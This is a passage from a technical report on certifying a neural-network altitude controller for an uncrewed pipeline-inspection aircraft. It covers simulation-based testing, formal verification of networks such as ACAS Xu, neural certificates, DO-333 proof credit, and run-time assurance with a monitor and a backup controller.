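### How the policy changes what it encounters

Even independent records of a human pilot's flights can't show how far the network's own errors would compound in closed loop, because the records are the same whether or not those errors compound. Suppose the network gives a wrong command in one of every 10,000 recorded situations. At 1,200 commands a minute, it would give an average of 0.12 wrong commands in a one-minute flight if errors had no lasting effect. If the first error took the aircraft into unfamiliar conditions where every later command was also wrong, the average would be about 70.

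Feedback can also reduce the effect of errors. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. Tested alone, one network was biased on one side of the line and the other made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. The simulated aircraft still taxied satisfactorily with either network connected to the steering controller, because the controller tolerated the errors. An error rate measured on recorded inputs can therefore overstate or understate the aircraft's failure rate, and only closed-loop tests can show which.

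### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Simulation makes it practical to run many closed-loop tests. With a network as small as the pipeline controller, a thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, could cover 3 billion flight hours in 125 days. Camera-based systems are slower to simulate. The simulator that He and Schumann used ran in real time and took about three minutes for each trip down the runway.

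Most simulated hours are uneventful, so importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for the difference. Suppose violent downdraughts occur on one flight in a million. A team simulates 1,000 flights, 500 of them with a downdraught, and 200 of those 500 hit the ground. The team weights each crash by the ratio of the real probability of its conditions to the simulated one, which is 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The estimated crash rate is 200 × 2 × 10⁻⁶/1,000, or 4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Ordinary simulation would need an average of 2.5 million flights to produce one such crash.

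The result is only as accurate as the assumed frequency of downdraughts. If they actually occur on one flight in 100,000, the crash rate is ten times higher than estimated, and the simulation will not reveal the error.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that further reduced the number of simulations needed to test a neural network that detects runways. The method fits a statistical model to the completed tests and uses it to choose new ones where the model is uncertain, near the predicted edge of a failure region, or inside one. It then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on this fast model instead of the slow simulator. Xwing was using the method to supplement FAA certification work on an autonomous cargo aircraft. The study varied the aircraft's glide angle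 and distance from the runway, so the estimate would leave out failures caused by other factors, such as glare, unless the simulated images contained them.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail instead of estimating how often failures occur. A second learning program controls the disturbances and is trained to make the system fail. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which favours likely disturbances. At the end, it receives a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to how far the system stayed from failure. For the pipeline aircraft, the disturbances could be gusts and altimeter errors, and the penalty could be the aircraft's lowest height above the ground.

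*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. Each simulated encounter involved two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. The pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search program controlled how they flew when they were not following an instruction. It made 2,000 attempts at each of 100 encounters, with up to 50 steps per attempt. In 18 encounters, it brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other.

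The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to a close approach and the program was searching for failures. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so it does not show that ACAS X was safe in them. To estimate failure rates, the FAA relied on mass simulation. In one set of 75 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 3.6 of every 10,000, compared with 4.4 for the existing system.

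A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for conditions in which only one fails. This would suit a retrained pipeline network, because it could find situations that the old weights handled safely but the new ones don't.

### From the simulator to the aircraft

None of these methods can find a hazard that the simulator leaves out, such as sinking air behind a ridge. One response is to measure the simulator's errors. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds how far the simulated motion can differ from the real motion for each state and command, with a stated probability that the bound holds. A designer could then require the simulated aircraft to stay above the floor by more than that bound.

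Another response is to combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm on picking up objects. They ran the same tasks in reality and in simulation, measured the average difference, and used it to correct a larger set of simulated results. For example, if the robot scores 80% in simulation and 70% in reality on the paired tasks, the method subtracts ten percentage points from the average of the larger simulated set.

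Adding 700 simulated tasks to 60 paired tasks narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the robot's average score from 0.187 to 0.16. Achieving the same precision with real trials alone would have taken at least about 25% more data. In another experiment, simulated and real scores were almost uncorrelated, and the extra simulations didn't help.

In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) imagine a gambler who bets against every possible value of the robot's true average score. Simulators help set the size and direction of each bet, but only real trials determine whether it wins. The method rules out a value once the gambler has multiplied the starting money by 20 betting against it, which happens to the correct value at most 5% of the time. The remaining values form a 95% confidence interval. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the 95%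 guarantee still holds. In tests that included walking robots, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those from nine existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

These savings are useful, but they concern average performance rather than rare disasters. Under the 3/n rule, sixty flights without a crash support an upper bound of only 5% on the crash rate per flight. Halving the width of a confidence interval is equivalent to having about four times as much data under Hoeffding's inequality. Even if the same saving applied to rare failures, which neither study tested, the 10⁻⁹ target would still require hundreds of millions of real hours.

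*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a way to evaluate an updated policy using flights made by the old, safe one, so the new policy need not fly before approval. The method applies importance sampling to whole flights. For each recorded command, it divides the probability that the new policy would have given that command by the probability that the old one would. The product of these ratios is the flight's weight in the estimate. If the new policy is 10% more likely to give each command, the weight reaches 117 after 50 commands, or two and a half seconds of the pipeline aircraft's flight. A few recordings can then dominate the estimate, so the method works best when the two policies are very similar.

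The team can repeat this for any number of updates while keeping the chance of ever approving an unsafe one below a chosen limit. In the simplest version, the first update uses half of the permitted chance, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the shares never add up to more than the whole. A poor simulator slows approval but doesn't weaken the guarantee. However, the method needs an old policy that varies its commands at random, and the pipeline network always gives the same command for the same input. The method also needs other evidence that the first policy was safe, and its guarantee covers an average cost, not the probability of a crash.

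### Which levels testing can support

Testing alone can support a failure rate suitable for DAL D, for which the FAA gives a figure of 10⁻³ per flight hour, for reference only. Twenty aircraft can fly the 3,000 hours needed in little more than five weeks.

A large fleet could support a DAL C claim by testing alone. Five hundred aircraft flying four hours a day would reach 300,000 hours in 150 days. The applicant would need permission to fly them all before certification, on routes and in weather typical of later service, and could not change the weights during the test. A smaller company would also have to rely on strong prior evidence or a well-checked simulator.

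The same 500 aircraft would need 41 years to support the DAL B target and about 4,100 years for DAL A. A monitor can reduce the testing the policy needs by limiting the harm a wrong command can do, but testing cannot practically support either target for the policy by itself. Tests are still worthwhile at these levels because they find faults, and a single crash in simulation can be enough to reject a policy.

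## Mathematical proof about the trained network

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, while testing covers only the situations that someone tried or simulated. Much of the research on such proofs grew out of an attempt to shrink ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system from the previous section.

### From a table to a network

ACAS X takes its instructions from a table that its designers computed in advance. They modelled an encounter as a sequence of states, each describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and assigned costs: very high for a collision, low for an unnecessary instruction. For each state s and instruction a, an optimisation program worked out the expected total cost

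Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′),

where c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, the sum covers all such states, and the minimum is over the next instruction a′. In flight, the computer looks up the current state and gives the instruction with the lowest cost.

The approved design is this table. RTCA's DO-385 (2018) sets the minimum performance for the version that crewed aircraft carry, and the FAA adopted it in a technical standard order, TSO-C219, under which manufacturers can seek approval for their equipment. RTCA's standard for the uncrewed version, DO-386 (2020), also uses tables, and neither standard relies on a neural network.

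A table is easier to examine than a network because each entry has its own meaning. Suppose the pipeline aircraft used a table of commanded vertical speeds, with an entry at every edge of its ten height bands, ten vertical-speed bands and six airspeed bands. That makes 11 × 11 × 7 = 847 entries. Between entries, the computer takes a weighted average of the eight surrounding ones, so the command lies between the smallest and largest of the eight. An engineer can therefore rule out a commanded descent anywhere between 50 and 75 metres by checking that none of the 154 entries at those two heights is a descent. Correcting one entry changes the commands only in the cells around it, whereas retraining a network can change commands elsewhere too.

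Tables have the disadvantage that their size multiplies with every added input. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how researchers replaced the table in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, with 45 neural networks that together are a thousandth of its size. Two of the system's seven inputs, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network is used. The other five (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) go into that network, which has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The network scores five possible instructions, which are a strong or weak turn to either side or no turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,000 weights, so at four bytes per weight all 45 occupy about 2.3 megabytes, which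 implies a table of over two gigabytes.

### How a verifier decides a property

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It proves the property for every input in the range, returns a counterexample, or stops without an answer. With ReLU networks, it can use the fact that each neuron has only two modes, either passing its input on unchanged or outputting zero. If the mode of every neuron is known, the network reduces to a linear formula.

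A network with two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Let x be the height above the 50-metre floor in tens of metres, and let the commanded vertical speed u, in metres per second, be

n₁ = ReLU(x), n₂ = ReLU(x − 1), u = 1 − n₁ + n₂.

The property is that the network never commands a descent between 50 and 70 metres, so u ≥ 0 for every x from 0 to 2.

The quickest method, bound propagation, carries ranges through the network one layer at a time. Here n₁ lies between 0 and 2, and n₂ between 0 and 1, so u is at least 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. This doesn't prove the property, but it doesn't disprove it either, because the bound combines n₁ = 2, which happens only at 70 metres, with n₂ = 0, which happens only at 60 metres or below.

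Splitting into cases removes the impossible combination. Since x is never negative, n₁ always equals x, and only n₂ needs a split:

- If x ≤ 1, then n₂ = 0 and u = 1 − x, which is at least 0.
- If x ≥ 1, then n₂ = x − 1 and u = 1 − x + x − 1 = 0.

The two cases cover every height in the range, so the property holds. If training had given n₂ a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the second case would give u = 0.1 − 0.1x, which is −0.1 at x = 2. The verifier would return 70 metres as a counterexample.

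Modern verifiers try to avoid splitting by using sloping bounds instead of fixed ranges. For any input z and any α between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) is at least αz. Applying this to n₂ gives u ≥ 1 − x + α(x − 1). With α = 0, the bound falls to −1 at 70 metres, as before. With α = 1, it is 0 everywhere, which proves the property without any split, so a good choice of α can save a lot of computation.

Each case is a stretch of the number line when the network has one input, and a solid region with flat sides when it has three. The verifier describes the region with linear constraints and uses linear programming to find the lowest command inside it. This becomes difficult because there can be so many regions. The pipeline network's 32 hidden neurons allow up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of modes, and 300 neurons allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these combinations are impossible or irrelevant,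 and the verifier can use bounds to eliminate many at once, but no known method avoids very long searches on every network.

A verifier can find faults that tests miss because it splits the range of inputs at the points where the network's behaviour changes. The airspeed spike described earlier, which added a descent of 5 metres per second around 31.1, had corners at 31.0, 31.1 and 31.2, where its neurons change mode. To prove that no command exceeds a descent of 5 metres per second, a verifier would split the stretch between 31.0 and 31.2 into separate cases. If the rest of the network commanded even a slight descent at 31.1, the verifier would return that airspeed as a counterexample, even though the tests at 30 and 35 had passed.

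### The size and speed of today's verifiers

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made the ACAS Xu networks a standard test for verifiers. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It let a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, repaired these inconsistencies one at a time, and split a neuron into cases only if repeated repairs failed. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original ACAS Xu problems took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The competition now gives verifiers 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems in its ACAS Xu set.

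*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks range from a few hundred weights to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes sloping bounds on a graphics processor, adjusts the slopes to tighten them, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds aren't enough. Second place went to vibecheck, which a Stony Brook University team created in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. In the 2025 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples, and gave no answer that the organisers judged wrong.

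Proofs about the largest networks can give a misleading impression of progress, because they cover very small ranges of inputs. The 138-million-weight network classifies photographs, and each problem is to determine whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change the answer. A proof for one photograph therefore provides little information about others. Another set of problems concerns cameras on indoor robots, with movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. ACAS Xu's properties, by contrast, cover large parts of the input space, which is feasible partly because each network has only five inputs. The pipeline network has three inputs and 353 weights, so proofs covering large parts of its input space should be easily feasible.

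Rounding causes problems even for small networks, because many verifiers are based on exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. CORA, a respected tool, had 2 wrong or incomplete answers under the strict rule and 20 under the looser one. A proof with almost no margin may therefore not hold on the aircraft's computer. The pipeline team could reduce this risk by proving a slightly stricter requirement than it needs, such as a climb of at least 0.01 metres per second instead of 0.

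The 2026 competition also introduced a language for stating properties, in which one property can refer to several networks or to the same network twice. This matters for two kinds of evidence from earlier sections, because a team could ask whether the onboard network's output ever differs from the trained network's by more than 0.05 metres per second, or whether changing the airspeed by 0.1 ever changes the command by more than 0.2.

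### Why safe outputs do not make a safe flight

One of the original ACAS Xu properties requires the network to command a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this doesn't show that the turn comes soon enough, or that the network won't reverse it a second later.

The pipeline aircraft has the same problem. Suppose a verifier proves that the network never commands a descent below 60 metres. The aircraft reaches 60 metres while descending at 5 metres per second, and it can slow its descent by only 1 metre per second each second. It needs 5²/(2 × 1) = 12.5 metres to level off, so it sinks to 47.5 metres even though every command satisfied the property.

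Closed-loop reachability includes the aircraft's motion in the proof. The analysis begins with a set R₀ of possible starting states. For each step k, it calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach next:

R_{k+1} ⊇ {F(x, π(x)) : x in R_k},

where π is the policy and F is a model of how the aircraft moves. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the flight is safe for that many steps.

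Exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so tools use larger, simpler ones, and the excess can grow. If the aircraft in the two-neuron example flies the commanded speed immediately, one second changes a height h between 50 and 60 metres to 0.9h + 6. Starting heights of 52 to 54 metres become 52.8 to 54.6, so the range narrows. An analysis that bounds the height and the command separately would give 52.6 to 54.8, because it adds the weakest climb to the lowest height and the strongest climb to the highest, although the highest aircraft actually receives the weakest climb. After five seconds, the true range is 1.2 metres wide and the calculated range is 3.2.

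Better tools use shapes that preserve the relation between state and command. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 tasks. These are some of the results for CORA, which also entered the verification competition:

| Task | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with 12 state variables | Settle at the target height within 5 seconds | Proved | 33 s |
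| Vertical collision avoidance, descending at 19.5 ft/s | Stay over 100 feet above or below the intruder for ten steps | Proved | 0.1 s |
| The same, descending at 28.5 ft/s | The same | Violated | 0.03 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach the goal in 6 seconds | Proved | 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | The same | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Keep to a speed limit for 40 seconds | Undecided | 95 s |

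Both collision-avoidance results assume that the pilot follows each instruction in the least helpful way allowed. In the docking task, simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated set grew too large to be useful. The navigation results suggest training on sets of states instead of single states as a remedy. Training this way made the proof for the second controller about 180 times faster, so a team that intends to prove something about its policy should plan for it before training.

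The starting sets in these tasks are small. The robot starts within a square 20 centimetres wide (in the model's units), and the intruder's relative altitude varies by only 4 feet. Covering an entire ODD this way would mean dividing it into many small pieces and completing a proof for each one.

### Working backwards from collisions

To cover the full operating range of the ACAS Xu networks, Bak and Tran worked backward from collisions. They first added a step that rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so the analysis can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its neurons.

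They then divided all possible near collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation, into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and kept only the states in which the network would have given the instruction that led there. It repeated this, going back one second at a time. If these steps reached back to a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, the program had found a path from a safe start to a near collision.

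The assumptions favoured the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed instructions at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. The original, unrounded networks failed in the same encounters. In one, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range but couldn't get clear. Another is more worrying because the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the failure.

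They did prove the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. In 150 million simulated encounters with the altitude difference fixed at zero, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. When the altitude difference was changing, 1.5 million simulations produced an average of only 0.07 collisions.

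The finding applies to early research networks, not to the approved ACAS X tables. The analysis also didn't include the table that the networks replaced, so it can't show which collisions the compression introduced. But it shows that years of proofs about single outputs had not established that the system would prevent collisions.

Rounding the inputs could help the pipeline team too. With steps of 1 metre in height and 0.1 metres per second in both speeds, its ODD contains about 3.75 million combinations, and a computer could quickly run the network on all of them. The team could also store the outputs in a 15-megabyte table and fly that instead of the network. For a controller this small, saving that much memory may not justify the extra evidence a network requires.

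### Certificates learned with the policy

Reachability analysis follows the aircraft step by step, usually for a limited time. A neural certificate, which is a mathematical function rather than a regulator's document, can support a claim about flights of any length. Developers train it as a second network, often together with the policy.

A barrier function B gives each state x a number. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, state three conditions:

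1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the rate of change of B is at least −α(B(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition lets B fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. A flight that starts with B at or above zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

For the pipeline aircraft, an engineer could write such a function by hand. While the aircraft descends at vertical speed v, let B = h − 50 − v²/2, the height above the floor minus the distance needed to level off. If a is the upward acceleration, B changes at the rate v(1 − a). Since v is negative, B doesn't fall if the aircraft accelerates upward at its maximum of 1 metre per second squared. In the earlier example, at 60 metres and 5 metres per second, B was already −2.5. The policy should have started levelling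 off at 62.5 metres, where B was zero. An aircraft with more complicated motion may have no such simple formula, so developers train a network to find a suitable function.

A Lyapunov function is a certificate of stability. It is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases throughout the motion, which proves that the machine settles at the target. It could be used to prove that the aircraft returns to its assigned height after a gust.

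A trained certificate may be wrong, so a verifier must check its conditions at every state in the region, using the same kinds of bounds and case splits as for any other network. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the developers add it to the training data and train both networks again. This repeats until the verifier succeeds or time runs out. The verification competition includes safety certificates for nine control tasks, but the tasks have only two to six state variables. Checking gets much harder with more variables, since a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points with three variables and a trillion with six.

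Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate during operation, and only near the machine's current state. At each step, their monitor calculates a region containing every state the machine could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its commands. The monitor doesn't need access to the policy. If the region includes an unsafe state, the monitor looks for the boundary where B is zero and checks the conditions there. Within each combination of neuron modes, the check is a set of linear constraints, as in the two-neuron example. If a check fails, the monitor can call a backup controller.

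The test case was a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a command every 0.1 seconds. Checking the certificate in advance took 50 seconds for the smallest network. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the check had produced no answer after more than two hours. The monitor took under 16 milliseconds per step on average, even with a 20-second lookahead. For a larger certificate that was known to be wrong, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 simulated flights with a 4-second lookahead, and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead.

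For an aircraft out of contact, these checks would have to finish on time at every step, and an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't establish a worst case. The monitor has the most to check when the aircraft is near the boundary, which is when a delay matters most. A warning means only that the certificate no longer rules out a crash, so a team that flies with an unproved certificate may have a safe aircraft that often abandons its inspections. Developers can also use the monitor during testing to find counterexamples and repair the certificate before the aircraft flies.

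### The credit DO-333 gives for proof

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use mathematical analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The applicant must state the requirement in a notation with one precise meaning, justify every assumption, and use a sound method, meaning one that never reports a property as true when it might be false. The applicant must still run some tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about software doesn't show that the hardware runs it correctly.

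If proof replaces tests, the applicant also needs a substitute for structural coverage. Under DO-333, the applicant must provide evidence that the analysis covers each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary parts.

A proof about the pipeline network could satisfy the first of these demands very well, since it covers every input in the stated range. Completeness is much harder to meet. The team might prove that the network never commands a descent below 60 metres, never exceeds 5 metres per second, and never reacts sharply to a small change in airspeed. But a network that always commands a gentle climb would also have these three properties, and it would be useless for inspecting pipelines. A complete set of requirements would have to specify an acceptable command for every input, and if the team could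 write that down, it might not need to train a network.

DO-333 therefore gives credit for particular requirements but doesn't replace the missing trace from requirements to weights. It also requires soundness, which rules out some verifiers. One competition entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as true when a thorough search finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. Others are sound only if rounding doesn't matter. Kaulen and colleagues would eventually like every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. An applicant would then have to show that the small checking program, rather than the large verifier, was correct.

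### What a proof assumes

Critics object that a proof holds only for the stated property and the modelled motion, which may differ from the aircraft's motion in real air. In one of the competition tasks, for example, verifiers must prove that a controller keeps a quadrotor stable, but the task models the quadrotor's motion with a small neural network trained to approximate it. The proof therefore applies only to that approximation.

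Simulated tests depend on the same kind of model, so that dependence is not a reason to prefer them. A proof at least requires the team to write down its assumptions, and engineers can then test each one separately. They can also replace an exact assumption with a range. Instead of assuming still air, the team could prove that the aircraft stays above 50 metres in any downdraught of up to 3 metres per second. Weather records can help show whether stronger downdraughts occur along the route. However, wider ranges make the calculated sets larger, so the proof may fail.

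The objection is weaker against counterexamples. The collisions Bak and Tran found happened with perfect sensors and a cooperative intruder, so the system failed under conditions that should have been easy. A real aircraft would also have to cope with noise and delay.

The reply is weakest for cameras, because nobody can define which images show a taxiway by setting limits on pixels. In one competition task, researchers joined an aircraft's taxiing controller to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing other variations in the scene. A verifier can then cover all positions and headings in a range, but only for images that the generator can produce. The proof doesn't cover rain, for example, if the generator wasn't trained to produce images of wet tarmac. The objection is much easier to answer for the pipeline aircraft,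 because its inputs are three physical quantities with known limits.

### Proofs of ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary programs have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work had historically required years of expert effort. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs.

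Nobody could review that much text, but Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so it doesn't matter if the AI sometimes writes nonsense. Most neural-network verifiers lack this protection. If vibecheck or any other verifier contains a bug, it can report a false property as proved, and the user may have nothing else to check.

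According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs apply only to 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they rely on a model of the processor and operating system. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, but they don't show that its answer is right.

A learned policy has no statement of good behaviour as simple as "the program does not crash", which fits in one line and means the same thing for almost any program. Proving that the pipeline aircraft's inference code is correct would not show that the policy is safe, because the same proof would hold with dangerous weights.

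The monitor and backup controller are better candidates for proof than the trained network, because their code is short and an engineer can state what it must do. If AI can write the proofs, even a small company could afford them.

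## Run-time assurance: guarantees from the system around the network

Run-time assurance (RTA) adds a monitor and a simpler backup controller to the aircraft. While the learned policy flies, the monitor checks what it is about to do, and the backup takes over before the aircraft reaches a state it can't recover from. If this works, the aircraft stays safe even when the network's weights are bad, so the applicant no longer has to show that the network is safe on its own.

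### From software upgrades to an aviation standard

The idea began as a way to replace control software without stopping the system it runs. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, describe a technology for doing this from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Because the new program might contain errors, Simplex kept a trusted one ready to take over. Lui Sha, one of the designers, broadened the argument in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a doctoral thesis under Sha, describes Simplex as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

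Airliners already had something similar. The Boeing 777 carries a sophisticated new flight controller and a second one based on the older 747's, according to lecture slides on Sha's article, also titled *using simplicity to control complexity*.

The paper *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces how run-time assurance (RTA) entered aviation standards. US Air Force researchers were using the name "run time assurance" by 2013. ASTM published a standard on it, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) covers any function that hasn't gone through accepted development assurance, and lists machine learning as an example. Under the standard, RTA can replace or supplement that assurance. Applicants use the standard to write requirements for their own RTA system, then add them to the aircraft's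 specification and verify them like any other requirements.

### The components and the assurance they need

| Component | ASTM's name | Job on the pipeline aircraft | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Complex Function | Commands climbs and descents | None assumed |
| Input checks | Input Manager | Validate the height, speed and terrain data | Full |
| Monitor | Safety Monitor | Decides whether the policy may keep control | Full |
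| Switch | RTA Switch | Passes on one controller's command | Full |
| Backup controller | Recovery Function | Levels off or climbs | Full |

"Full" here means the level the safety assessment sets for the policy's function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if that function needs level A, so do all four components that protect it.

The input checks use known physics to compare independent measurements. If the altimeter shows the aircraft's height above the ground falling by 10 metres in two seconds while the vertical-speed sensor shows a descent of 2 metres per second, the two disagree by 6 metres. Over hilly country, rising ground might explain the difference, so the check also needs a terrain map.

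ASTM's working group was still debating whether the policy's command should go through the input checks before it reaches the monitor and the switch. Checking it makes sense because a faulty network can output "not a number", a special value that computers produce after an invalid calculation. Comparing this value with a limit always gives false, so a monitor that rejects commands above the limit would let it through, while one that accepts only commands at or below the limit would stop it.

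ASTM distinguishes the bound that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. For the pipeline aircraft, these are the 50-metre floor and the 70-metre takeover height. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the RTA system, whatever the policy did to cause it. The policy may operate only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and a backup can deal with it. If the backup can level off only in air sinking at 3 metres per second or less, the ODD has to exclude stronger downdraughts, even if the policy handles them well.

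Some of the standard's examples would not suit an aircraft out of contact because they rely on a pilot as a backup. In one that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a machine-learning autopilot has an automatic backup and then a pilot as a second backup. In another, a human safety pilot backs up an adaptive neural controller. The German Aerospace Center's example, a cargo aircraft with a geofence (a boundary it must not cross), needs no pilot intervention. If the aircraft breaches the boundary, the RTA system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area.

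### Why the policy cannot break the guarantee

Let A be the set of allowed states, which for a height controller means every state above the floor. Being in A is not enough. An aircraft 1 metre above the floor and descending at 20 metres per second is still in A, but it can't stop in time. The safe set S is smaller and has two properties:

1. Every state in S is also in A.
2. If the aircraft is in S and the backup controller gives the command, the next state is in S too.

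At each step, the policy proposes a command u in the current state x. The monitor uses a model of the aircraft, F, to predict the next state F(x, u). If F(x, u) lies in S, the switch passes on u; otherwise it passes on the backup's command β(x). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives this rule as its basic Simplex algorithm.

An aircraft that starts in S stays in S for the whole flight. Suppose it is in S at step k. If the monitor accepts the policy's command, the next state is in S because the monitor has just checked that it is. If the monitor rejects the command, the next state is in S by property 2. Either way, the aircraft is in S at step k + 1. The same reasoning applies at every later step, and since S lies inside A, the aircraft never goes below the floor.

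The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chose u, so the conclusion is the same whether the policy is a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random-number generator.

Property 2 needs its own proof for each aircraft. Let z be the height above the floor and v the descent speed, and let the backup reduce v by a metres per second each second. The aircraft needs v²/(2a) metres to level off, so S contains the states where z is at least v²/(2a). After the backup has braked for a short time Δ, the height is z − vΔ + aΔ²/2 and the descent speed is v − aΔ. Then

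z − vΔ + aΔ²/2 − (v − aΔ)²/(2a) = z − v²/(2a).

Braking does not change the margin, so an aircraft that had enough room when the backup took over still has enough room at every moment until it is level.

### The assumptions

The guarantee holds only if all of these are true:

- The aircraft is in the safe set when the policy first takes control.
- The model predicts the aircraft's real motion, or at least bounds it. Air sinking behind a ridge could invalidate the prediction.
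- The monitor knows the height and speed to within a stated error.
- The backup achieves the braking that the proof credits it with, including with ice on the wings or a weak battery.
- The monitor, switch and backup finish their work on time, and the policy can't delay or corrupt them.
- The allowed set leaves out every hazard that matters. A power line 60 metres above the ground is above the floor, so a monitor that knows only the floor offers no protection against it.
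- The backup can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. Level flight at the floor is safe only until the ground rises or the battery runs out, so the backup eventually needs somewhere to go. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling for fixed-wing aircraft and coming to rest for those that can land vertically.

Most of the assumptions concern sensors, motion and timing, which engineers know how to measure and test, and none concerns the network's weights. The assumption about measurement is perhaps the weakest for the pipeline aircraft, because the policy and the monitor may use the same altimeter. If snow makes the altimeter read 10 metres too high, the policy descends too far and the monitor allows it. To protect against bad measurements as well as bad commands, RTA needs a monitor with an independent source of measurements.

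### Where the switch must come

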